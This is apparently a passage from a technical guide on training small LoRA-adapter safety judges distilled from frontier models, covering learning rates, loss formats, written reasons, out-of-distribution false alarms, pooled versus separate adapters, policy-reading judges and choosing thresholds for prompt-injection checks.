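According to Thinking Machines, an adapter's rank should be high enough for it to store more information than the training data contains. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per weight. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 5,000 labels carry at most 5,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices of the 3B model has 1.5 million weights and could store about 3 million bits, 600 times as much. Adding a 34-token reason to every label, at roughly one bit per token, raises the total to about 175,000 bits, still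 well below the adapter's capacity.

Capacity doesn't explain why people use rank 16, but an adapter with enough capacity can still learn slowly. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on mathematics and code rose with rank. Alderete and colleagues kept the rank at 16 throughout, so their results don't show whether this also holds for safety checks. Avinash and colleagues used rank 8, and the medical judge distilled from a 27B model used rank 32, so rank 16 is a reasonable middle value. An operator who wants a formal guarantee about accuracy on new messages has a reason to try much smaller adapters.

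### Scaling and the learning rate

The factor s that scales a LoRA correction is usually α/r, where r is the rank, so *IndicGuard*'s α of 32 at rank 16 gives s = 2. Alderete and colleagues divided α by the square root of the rank instead, so their α of 64 at rank 16 gives s = 64/√16 = 16.

The effect of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, depends on the scaling factor s. B starts at zero, and the usual optimiser, Adam, changes each of its entries by about the learning rate in the first step, so the correction to the layer's output changes in proportion to s times the learning rate. At the same learning rate, the first step changes the output eight times as much in Alderete and colleagues' setup as in *IndicGuard*'s. Copying a learning rate from a paper without also copying its scaling factor can easily ruin a run.

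Thinking Machines found that when the LoRA update is scaled by s = α/r, the best learning rate changes by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that in some other setups the best learning rate falls as the rank rises.

LoRA generally needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines warns in its *lora primer* that people often forget to raise it when they switch. Alderete and colleagues followed this rule, using 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. At those rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on the encoder and by 2.7–2.8 points on the two decoder versions that didn't include a reason. Ten of the 15 LoRA encoders scored below the worst fully fine-tuned one.

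The team then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, with five seeds per rate. They scored these runs on a separate validation set, so the percentages aren't comparable with those in the first table.

| Learning rate, relative to the original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
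| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

Full fine-tuning gives nearly the same result over an eightfold range of learning rates. LoRA does equally well at low rates but has already lost 3 points at the rate the team first used. When the team repeated the main comparison with each method at its best rate, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. That difference is well below the 2 points the team had set before the runs as the smallest that would matter, so the original gap came from the learning rate.

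The unusual scaling may explain why a learning rate of 0.0002 was too high. With s = 16, the first steps are as large as they would be at a rate of 0.0016 with s = 2. The team didn't run a full search on the decoder, but halving the rate raised the score of the LoRA version with a verdict word by 1.7 points, so too high a rate probably explains some of the decoder's gap as well.

Lee and colleagues found that of 64 papers proposing or studying improved versions of LoRA, fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for plain LoRA and nine variants, the best results were within 1–2% of one another. An operator can therefore use plain LoRA and spend the time tuning the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly found that plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most of the alternatives.

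A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce scores. Lee and colleagues tested Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with a batch size of 16, meaning 16 examples per step. Plain LoRA scored 10% at a learning rate of 0.000011, 20% at 0.0002 and under 2% at 0.002. Batch size matters much less. With the rate fixed at 0.00002, none of the three batch sizes they tried scored above 12%, but all three reached about 20% with a tuned rate. Larger batches needed higher rates. Thinking Machines also found that large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning, so a batch size of 16 or 32 is a sensible choice.

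If accuracy is equal, LoRA is better than full fine-tuning for this job because it needs less memory and leaves the backbone unchanged, so other checks can share it. Li and colleagues' rule of thumb for full fine-tuning is 16 GB of GPU memory per billion weights, or about 51 GB for the 3B backbone. *IndicGuard* trained a 4B model on two old GPUs with 14.5 GB each by storing the frozen weights at four bits.

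### Three forms of answer and their losses

Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The three answer formats in Alderete and colleagues' study differ in which probabilities count toward the loss.

The classic form is a classification head, a small new network g on top of the backbone with one output for "safe" and one for "unsafe". If h is the list of numbers that the backbone produces and y is the correct label, the loss is

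L = −log softmax(g(h))_y

The loss is 0.11 when the head gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives a probability of 0.1. The head starts from random weights, so the engineer trains all of it alongside the adapter.

A decoder can instead write its verdict as a word, using the output layer it already has. For a message x and a target text z, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(z_t | x, z_<t)

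where z_t is the target's t-th token and z_<t is everything before it. Here the target is just the verdict word and a token that marks the end. The probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for Ettin, so training also moves probability away from every word that isn't a verdict. Luna-2's restricted softmax needs this to have happened.

In the third form, the target continues with a one-sentence reason. The formula is the same, but it sums over an average of 37 tokens instead of two.

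With LoRA, a written verdict scored 0.7 points higher than a head, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.1). Alderete and colleagues had expected the written verdict to do worse, because the output layer is frozen and the adapter can only change its input. The written verdict is simpler to run in a system with many checks because it doesn't require storing a separate head for each one.

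The training loss should be summed over only the answer tokens. If the input is included, nearly all the training on an example with a 1,250-token message and a two-token answer goes into predicting what the customer wrote. *IndicGuard* excluded the input for this reason. Each verdict should also be a single token. Ettin's vocabulary has one token for "Safe" but splits "Unsafe" into two, so Alderete and colleagues used lower-case verdicts.

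### Adding soft labels

The losses above assume a definite label. For soft labels, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the usual loss, which mixes the two kinds of target:

L = (1 − λ) · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + λ · (−log p_student(y))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The engineer chooses λ. At λ = 1 the student learns only from the definite labels, and at λ = 0 it learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

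With two possible answers, the KL term is easy to write out. If the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability q and the student gives it p, the part that training can change is

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

Suppose four of the judge's five votes were "unsafe", so q = 0.8. The loss is 0.50 if the student predicts 0.8 and 0.93 if it predicts 0.99. With a hard "unsafe" label, the same change in prediction would lower the loss from 0.22 to 0.01, so training would push the student toward certainty on a message that split the judge's votes.

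The mixture is useful when a person has reviewed some of the labels. If the reviewer says "safe" and λ is 0.5, the student trains towards 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. For rows that nobody has reviewed, λ can stay at 0.

The published loss also includes a temperature τ, which divides the logits before the softmax. If the two logits differ by 1.5, the probability of the likelier answer is 0.82 at τ = 1 and 0.68 at τ = 2. Higher temperatures expose small differences between unlikely answers, which is much more helpful with a hundred categories than with two. An operator with vote shares has no logits to divide and can leave τ out.

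A judge can work without soft labels. Cruz Filho and colleagues trained only on definite verdicts, and their best students were almost as good as the teacher. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that copying a teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, so cases the student scores at 0.8 may not be unsafe 80% of the time.

### What a written reason adds

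Adding a reason after the verdict raised the LoRA decoder from 78.7% to 82.7%. With the same change, full fine-tuning gained only 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Alderete and colleagues generated the reasons with Ministral 3 8B, a general open-weight model. They gave it each prompt with its human label and asked for one sentence on what the prompt requested and why that justified the label.

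The longer target might have helped simply because it gave the model more tokens to learn from. The team tested this by replacing the reasons with other sentences.

| Text after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58% |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3% | 44% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 41% |
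| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29% |

A fixed sentence of the same length adds no accuracy, so the gain can't come from the extra tokens. The model memorises that sentence within a few hundred steps and then learns nothing more from it. Accuracy is highest when each prompt is paired with its own reason, presumably because writing the reason forces the model to represent the request in the prompt. A reason from an unrelated prompt also helps, though less, and the team has no firm explanation for this.

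The 4.0-point gain from including a reason is probably an overestimate. The learning rate for the version without a reason was too high for it, and at half that rate it scored 80.4%, which reduces the gain to 2.3 points. Nobody retrained the version with a reason at the lower rate, which might have improved it too.

The model writes its reason after the verdict, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the server can stop at the verdict without changing the verdict's probability. The reason therefore adds no computation at run time. During training, its 34 tokens add less than 3% to the computation for a 1,250-token message.

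If the frontier judge explains its verdicts, the engineer can use those explanations as the reasons in the training text. Where the judge wrote the reason before the verdict, the engineer only needs to move the verdict to the front. Otherwise, the student would learn to generate the full reason for every live message before giving a verdict.

In the experiment, Ministral justified labels that people had assigned, whereas in distillation a frontier judge justifies its own labels, including the wrong ones. A wrong label might do more damage when it comes with a plausible argument, but Alderete and colleagues didn't test this.

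### Messages unlike the training data

Alderete and colleagues also tested every model on three datasets that were not used in training. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of them harmful requests disguised to get past a filter. ToxicChat contains messages from real users. OR-Bench mostly contains harmless prompts that look alarming, with a smaller set of harmful ones. For comparison, the team prompted Ministral 3 8B to act as a judge without further training.

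| Model | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench: harmless prompts flagged | OR-Bench: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% | 89.0% |
| Encoder, head, full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% | 78.4% |
| Decoder, head, full | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% | 72.4% |
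| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 81.8% |
| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% | 88.4% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% | 93.0% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% | 94.7% |

Every trained model beats the 8B on Aegis 2.0, but all of them do worse than it on WildJailbreak, where several are barely better than guessing. False alarms are an even bigger problem. The trained models flag 27–66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, while the 8B flags 2–3% and still catches more of the harmful ones. An operator who tested only on messages like the training data would have picked a model that blocks a quarter or more of harmless prompts like these.

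Raising the threshold doesn't solve this because the models rank alarming but harmless prompts above some harmful ones, so no threshold can separate the two. Alderete and colleagues set the threshold of each classifier that has a head so that it caught as many harmful OR-Bench prompts as the 8B model did. At those thresholds, the classifiers flagged 30–87% of the harmless prompts.

The written reason helps much more here than on Aegis 2.0. With LoRA, it cuts false alarms on OR-Bench from 66% to 29% and raises the WildJailbreak score from 55.7% to 69.0%. On ToxicChat, it makes the decoder do better than the 8B's verdict. But the 29% false-alarm rate is still eleven times the 8B's, and it is an average across seeds with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. Two adapters trained on identical data can have very different false-alarm rates, so each one needs to be tested.

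Some of the false alarms may come from the training data. Aegis 2.0 has a second training file that repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts, which raises the unsafe share to 59%. Adding harmless examples that resemble unsafe ones would probably reduce false alarms, though the study didn't test this.

*IndicGuard* reports a false-alarm rate of 0% on XSTest, a similar collection with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, but that figure seems to be calculated from a single prompt. The published percentages match a run over all 450 prompts in which the model flagged 263 and the scoring treated 449 as unsafe, leaving only one counted as safe. If the model did flag 263, at least 63 of those were safe, so the true false-alarm rate would be at least 25%, which is close to the better results in the table above.

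It is unclear how far these results apply to a typical distilled judge. The Ettin models are an eighth the size of a 3B backbone. The 8B model is twenty times larger than the Ettin models and comes from another family, and its original training may have included the test collections. The study covers only prompts, not replies or whole conversations, and uses one training corpus. The decoders that write a verdict process only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, which cuts off most of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks.

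A larger backbone might keep more of its ability to recognize harmless requests. The 8B model is small enough to serve as the backbone, and it would have been useful to test whether it keeps its 2.6% false-alarm rate after adapter training. Until someone runs that experiment, operators should assume that training on a narrow dataset can make a model worse on everything else, and should compare the adapter with the same backbone using only a prompt.

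### Starting values

These values suit a yes-or-no check with a few thousand labels.

| Setting | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Backbone | General instruction-tuned decoder with 3–4 billion weights |
| Matrices | All seven in every layer |
| Rank and scaling | Rank 16, α = 32, s = α/r = 2 |
| Learning rate | Try 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0004 |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Training length | Three passes over 5,000 examples, about 940 steps |
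| Target text | Verdict word, full stop, one-sentence reason, end token |
| Loss | On the target text only, with a soft label for the verdict if available |
| Seeds | Three for each learning rate |

The range of learning rates extends lower than a direct conversion from Alderete and colleagues' results would give, because larger models usually need lower rates. Their pilot runs took about 750 steps to settle, so an operator with only 1,000 examples needs more passes over the data. For runs under about 100 steps, Thinking Machines suggests raising the LoRA rate to around 15 times the rate for full fine-tuning, because the LoRA matrix B starts at zero and takes time to grow.

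Four rates with three seeds each make 12 runs. At ten minutes a run and $2.74 an hour, the search costs about $5.50. The engineer should compare the runs on a validation set separate from the gold set. Alderete and colleagues estimate that picking the best of five rates on the test set could raise a score by one point through luck.

### Signs of a bad run

Many faults don't produce an error message. The software that attaches adapters raises an error only if none of the matrix names match, so a misspelled name can leave half the layers without an adapter. Counting the trainable weights catches this, since a rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices of Llama-3.2-3B should have 24,313,856. Alderete and colleagues made a related mistake. They left most of the new head at its random starting values in one version and had to repeat all 15 runs.

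Text preparation causes other silent failures. The software can add the start-of-text token twice, or truncate a long message and lose the instruction to give a verdict. Printing a few examples exactly as the model receives them takes a minute and reveals both errors. Counting the rows also helps because Aegis 2.0 stores its training set in two files, and it is easy to load only one.

The loss on the verdict word shows whether the model has learned anything from the messages. If half the examples are violations, a model that ignores the message can get this loss down to 0.69. If 5% are violations, it can reach 0.20 by always answering "safe" with 95% confidence. A model whose loss levels off at the value for its dataset has learned only how common violations are. When the target includes a reason, the engineer has to track the verdict's loss separately, because most of the total loss comes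 from the reason's tokens.

Written answers can run on until they hit the length limit, and Alderete and colleagues discarded one seed because over 1% of its reasons did. Another quick check is to type the test prompts in capitals. This lowered their trained models' scores by 8 to 23 points, and the models trained with reasons lost the least.

Disagreement between seeds often means the learning rate is too high. The LoRA encoder's standard deviation between seeds was 2.0 points at the original rate and 0.7 at the tuned one. It reached 11.8 points at the highest rate in the search. If three seeds differ by several points, the engineer should try a lower rate before paying for more labels.

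## Choosing between one adapter per check and one judge for all checks

An operator with ten checks can train ten adapters, each on the labels for one check, or train a single pooled adapter on all the labels, with a question in the prompt indicating which check to apply. A policy-reading judge also takes its question from the prompt, but it is trained on so many differently worded rules that it can answer questions that never appeared in training.

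### Updates and owners

Separate adapters are the easiest to maintain. If the privacy team narrows its definition of personal data, an engineer relabels that check's messages, retrains one adapter in about ten minutes and tests it on one gold set. The other nine checks keep giving the same verdicts because their adapters and the backbone haven't changed. Each team can own its check, and a failed training run damages only that check. Goel and colleagues also point out that a team can quickly retrain a small adapter on fresh data when attackers change their methods.

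With a pooled adapter, changing one definition can alter the verdicts on all ten checks. Retraining on ten sets of 5,000 labels would take about 100 minutes on an H100 and cost less than $5, but the engineer also has to test the new version on all ten gold sets. If it is better on personal data and worse on threats, two teams have to agree on whether to release it.

The argument for pooling is that safety checks require many of the same skills, such as tracking who said what in a conversation and telling a threat from a news report about one. Ten separate adapters would each have to learn these skills from a fraction of the labels. A pooled adapter can also process a conversation once and reuse the KV cache for all ten checks, provided the prompt puts the conversation before the question.

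### Splitting the labels among eight judges

Zhang (2026), in *Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral*, measured how much separate training can reduce accuracy. Splitting about 100,000 examples among eight LoRA judges, or roughly 12,500 each, lowered accuracy by 10.05 percentage points, to about 67%. Starting each judge from a shared, already trained judge recovered the loss and brought accuracy to 76.85%.

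The judges with a shared start were also eight specialists, so specialising did not cause the lower accuracy. 12,500 examples were probably too few to teach a model both how to judge and what one check requires. Khan and Misri's encoder gained little after its first 1,400 examples, but its messages were easy enough for a word-count classifier to reach 85.9%, while Zhang's judges got almost a quarter of cases wrong even with the shared start. A check on refund promises is probably closer in difficulty to Khan and Misri's task and would lose less accuracy from separate training.

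Luna-2's adapters are also separate, and their reported F1 scores range from 0.89 to 0.95. The simplest explanation is that they had more data. Goel and colleagues used about 30,000 examples for the personal data check and about 100,000 for context adherence, so one Luna-2 check can have as many examples as all of Zhang's judges together. Labels from other checks help an adapter much less when it has that many examples of its own.

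But data volume isn't the only possible explanation, because Goel and colleagues also say 2,000–5,000 examples are enough, fewer than Zhang's judges had. They never trained a pooled adapter for comparison, so separate training could have lowered accuracy without their noticing. Any such loss could be large on context adherence, where Luna-2's F1 was barely above what always giving the same answer would score. Galileo's customers may also be getting a shared start. Galileo's *Luna Studio*, a product page for custom judges, describes the training step as a "LoRA fine-tune on the Luna 2 SLM" (small language model). If that model has already learned Galileo's ready-made checks, a customer with 3,000 training rows gets the same kind of benefit Zhang's judges had, but a plain Llama backbone would give no such benefit.

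### Building on a shared judge

An engineer who has trained a pooled adapter, with matrices A₀ and B₀, can build specialists on it in two ways. One is to copy A₀ and B₀ into each new adapter and continue training on a single check's labels. The backbone stays as it was, and the adapter file is no larger than before. The other is to merge the pooled adapter into the backbone and train a new adapter on top:

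h = (W + s·B₀A₀)x + s·BAx

B starts at zero, so the new judge initially behaves exactly like the pooled judge. However, every specialist now depends on the merged backbone, so improving the shared judge later means retraining them all. Copying avoids this, so it suits checks with different owners.

A specialist adapter may need very few labels of its own. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) first trained a 14B model to decide which of two answers is better, using about 8,500 transcripts of several models debating a case and then reinforcement learning. It then added a LoRA adapter for each new domain, using 200–500 labelled examples.

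| Benchmark | Trained 14B judge | With domain adapter |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| RewardBench | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| PPE | 45.6% | 46.7% |

The adapters add 1.1 to 3.5 points. The shared training helped more, having already raised the same model from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. Two hundred examples were enough for some improvement, and each additional example helped less after 500.

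These benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, not whether it can tell if a single message breaks a rule. The judge also writes a full debate before its verdict, so it is much slower than a one-token judge. Qian and colleagues didn't train an adapter on the original 14B model with the same few hundred examples, so their results, unlike Zhang's, don't isolate the benefit of the shared starting point.

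Zhang's second experiment arranges judges with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights in a cascade. Learned rules determine whether to accept a smaller judge's verdict or pass the case to a larger one. The cascade was right on 89.40% of cases, against 84.75% for the 8B judge alone, and used 41.5% of the compute. On at least 4.65% of all cases, then, it must have accepted a correct verdict from a smaller judge where the 8B judge would have been wrong. An operator with one judge for all checks needs three models and one set of rules to build such a cascade, while ten checks with separate adapters would need 30 adapters and probably ten sets of rules.

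### Judges that read the policy

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built *Shieldstral*, a policy-reading judge with 3 billion weights. Its prompt tells it how strict to be, asks a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and includes the content itself. The score is a softmax over "yes" and "no", much like Luna-2's. Because the question comes before the content, a server can't reuse the content's KV cache from one question to the next.

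The training set has 54.1 million samples. Most come from public text datasets with incompatible category lists, which the developers converted into yes-or-no questions. Another 4.5 million involve images. For the remaining 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a similar one. Each rewritten text appears with "yes" for the first rule and "no" for the second, so a model that only detects harm in general can't fit the labels.

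The developers tested the judge on a separately designed list of 52 categories, which are so narrow that a text about a kidnapping counts as "no" for a question about physical violence. The table shows results on their validation set. Its last column contains estimates based on the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | "No" cases wrongly flagged (estimate) |
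|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 8–10% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | about 50% |
| Merge of three models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 12–13% |

About 62% of the cases are violations, so always answering "yes" would score 77%. The judge trained on public data scores lower because it misses more than half of the violations of unfamiliar rules. Adding generated data fixes the recall, but the judge then flags about half of the texts that break a similar rule but not the one being checked.

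The final version averages the weights of three models: the one trained on everything (0.6), the one trained on public data (0.3) and a general chat model (0.1). Merging removes most of the false alarms but also lowers recall somewhat. All the versions use a threshold of 0.5, and raising it might have had part of the same effect. The generated data also lowered F1 on the Aegis 2.0 validation set from 88.5% to 87.1%, a small example of one kind of training data hurting another task in a shared judge.

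On the final test, *Shieldstral* scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On ordinary text safety benchmarks, both averaged 84.9%. Few operators could assemble 54 million samples, but smaller projects have also trained judges that read a policy.

Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, trained Gemma-3-12B to follow a rubric, a list of criteria in the prompt. About 28,000 examples used a fixed, human-curated rubric. For another 27,000, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, usually with three to six criteria, based on each exchange and its human label. The researchers applied each generated rubric to its own case and discarded it if the verdict didn't match the label.

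The first two of ten training passes used only the fixed rubric. The share of generated rubrics then rose by ten percentage points per pass, reaching 80% in the last. The researchers tested the judge on 520 exchanges about financial risks under three rubrics: whether the reply carries out a harmful behaviour, whether it breaks a stated policy, and whether it helps an attacker reach a malicious financial goal.

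| Judge | Behaviour rubric | Policy rubric | Financial rubric | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, prompted | 91.4% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 6.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, prompted | 92.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the fixed rubric | 93.2% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 1.4 |
| Trained on both kinds, mixed throughout | 92.8% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 3.6 |
| Trained on both kinds, gradual schedule | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.8 |

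Mixing in the generated rubrics from the start made the judge worse than leaving them out. The gradual schedule scored an average of 3.8 points higher than the mixture, or about 20 of the 520 cases. This is decent evidence that order matters, though the main results come from a single training run. The difference in range between the gradual schedule and the fixed rubric is only three or four cases.

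A small range could also mean that the judge ignores its rubric. The correct answers are the same under all three rubrics, so a judge that always applied one fixed idea of harm would have a range of zero. Lim and colleagues show that rewording the criteria barely affects their judge, but they do not show that a real change of policy would change its verdicts.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for that purpose in *AdaGuard*. Some of its examples have the same AI agent log but differ in a permission or an exception in the policy. They trained judges of three sizes on 10,939 examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Each judge writes an explanation and then lists any broken rules. The table gives the judges' accuracy on the researchers' own test and on DynaBench, a collection of policies from the makers of DynaGuard, another judge that reads policies. About half the cases in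 each test are violations.

| Judge | AdaGuard's own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard 8B beats DynaGuard 8B on the test that AdaGuard's developers built but loses to it on DynaBench, so the ability to apply one kind of policy transfers only partly to another. The smallest AdaGuard does reasonably well on familiar kinds of policy but performs at about chance level on DynaBench. A tiny backbone may therefore be adequate for fixed checks but useless for applying new ones. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with fixed categories, catches only 2% of DynaBench's violations even with the policy in its prompt.

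With 51–100 rules in the policy, AdaGuard 8B was still right 88.4% of the time about whether the agent had broken any of them. Across the whole test, though, it identified only 66% of the broken rules. One pass can therefore replace dozens of checks if the operator only needs to know whether any rule was broken, but not if each rule has its own owner and response.

A general model prompted with the policy also makes errors. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) places AI agents in situations that encourage them to break a policy. External judges that were given the policy but no further training, including GPT-6 Luna, missed 10–17% of the violations. A guard trained on such policies missed about 8%, in both familiar and new domains.

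None of these projects compares a policy-reading judge with separate adapters trained on the same labels, so the accuracy an operator gives up for flexibility is still unknown.

### A decision rule

The choice depends first on how often the definitions change. Relabelling, retraining and retesting a check can take days, so a rule that changes every few weeks needs a judge that reads the policy, preferably one with at least 4 billion weights. For stable rules, the choice depends on the number of checks and the labels available for each.

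| Checks | Labels per check | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, changing every few weeks | A gold set only | Policy-reading judge |
| One or two, stable | A few thousand | Separate adapters on a general backbone |
| Three or more, stable | A few thousand to 30,000 | Pooled adapter, then a copy for each check with further training |
| Three or more, stable | Over 30,000 | Separate adapters on a general backbone |
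| Dozens, stable | A few hundred or none | Policy-reading judge, with small adapters for the checks it does badly |

The boundary of 30,000 labels is a rough guess, based on the loss Zhang found at 12,500 and the amounts Goel and colleagues used. An operator with about that many labels can train one check both ways and compare the results on a validation set. If they differ no more than runs with different random seeds do, the shared start isn't worth the extra dependency for checks of similar difficulty with at least as many labels.

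## Testing the distilled judge before release

Whichever design the operator chooses, each check has to pass several tests before it goes live, because a single F1 score can hide most of the failures that matter in production. Some tests need only the gold set and a few minutes of GPU time, while others need extra messages and a day or two of reading.

### Agreement with people

The first test compares answers from people, the frontier judge and the distilled judge. Suppose the gold set contains 200 violations and the two judges perform as follows.

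| | Student catches it | Student misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher catches it | 166 | 14 |
| Teacher misses it | 8 | 12 |

The teacher's recall is 90% and the student's is 87%. The student missed 14 violations that its teacher caught, and more training data or a better backbone might recover them. Both judges missed another 12, which usually points to a problem with the check's wording or the teacher's prompt. Retraining the student on the same labels won't fix those. A second table sorts the false alarms on safe messages in the same way.

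The 3-point gap is uncertain because it depends only on the 22 messages on which the judges differ. The difference is 14 − 8 = 6 messages, with a standard error of about √22, or 4.7 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.6 to 7.6 points, so 200 violations are too few to show that distillation made the judge worse.

Agreement with the teacher can't replace this test because models share many of their mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev and a second commercial classifier from a different vendor, built on a different backbone. In both cases, the judges agreed with one another more often than with human labels.

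### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the threshold, but not on how common attacks are. Precision depends on both. If π is the share of messages that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than live traffic does. The table shows how this difference affects the results of a prompt-injection check with 94% recall and a 3% false-positive rate.

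| | Test set, 30% attacks | One day's traffic, 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks | 300 | 1,000 |
| Attacks caught | 282 | 940 |
| Safe messages wrongly flagged | 21 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 93% | 3% |
| F1 | 0.935 | 0.059 |

Both columns use the same judge and threshold. An operator who read only the first column would expect about one flag in 14 to be a mistake, but would then find 32 false alarms for every real attack.

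Published evaluations rarely show how precision changes with the attack rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that search an AI agent's logs for signs of an attack. In test sets with both normal and anomalous logs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the examples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the researchers' own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

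An operator seldom knows the true attack rate before release, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests running a check only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. For example, the operator might run the injection check only when the chatbot is about to send money. If that leaves 10,000 messages a day, 500 of them attacks, the same judge catches 470 attacks and wrongly flags 285 harmless messages, so its precision rises to 62%. The 500 attacks in the rest of the traffic go unchecked, which is acceptable only if they can do little harm.

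### Setting the threshold

The operator can choose the threshold by starting from the number of false alarms it can bear. If that number is B a day and the product receives N messages, the highest acceptable false-positive rate is

F = B / (N × (1 − π))

Suppose people review every flag and have time for 500 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work, or two full-time reviewers. With a million messages a day, 0.1% of them attacks, F is 500 / 999,000, or 0.05%, which is one sixtieth of the rate in the example.

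Finding the matching threshold takes a large random sample of traffic, but people need to label very little of it. The engineer runs the judge over 200,000 logged messages, which takes about an hour on an H100 and costs around $3. A reviewer then reads the messages from the highest score down and stops at the hundredth false alarm. That message's score is the threshold, because 100 is 0.05% of 200,000. The sample contains about 200 attacks, so the reviewer reads at most about 300 messages, which takes ten hours.

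Sample size matters because the number of false alarms varies by chance. A threshold set at the hundredth false alarm will produce roughly 400–600 false alarms a day in live traffic. With a sample of 20,000 messages, the reviewer would stop at the tenth false alarm, and the daily number could be from about 240 to 850.

The engineer then measures recall on the gold set's violations at the new threshold, which will be lower than at the old one. The next table gives an estimate of the drop, assuming the logits of attacks and of safe messages follow bell curves of the same width.

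| False alarms a day | False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,970 | 3% | 94% | 940 | 3% |
| 9,990 | 1% | 87% | 866 | 8% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 64% | 635 | 39% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 56% | 558 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 39% | 388 | 80% |

Real scores rarely fit bell curves this far into the tails, so the operator has to measure recall rather than rely on the table. But a drop from 94% to something like 56% is realistic. The operator should use recall at a 0.05% false-positive rate to decide whether the check is good enough to release and to compare judges, since a judge with a slightly lower F1 can easily have higher recall at that rate. An operator who sends flags to a frontier judge can tolerate many more false alarms than one who sends them all to people.

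Another way to choose is by cost. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses the formula

cost = (1 − π) × F + π × λ × M

where M is the share of attacks missed and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. At the 3% setting, the judge raises 32 false alarms for each attack it catches, so it is better than having no judge only if λ is above 32. That is plausible for an attack that empties an account, but not for one that makes the chatbot write a rude poem.

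### Calibration

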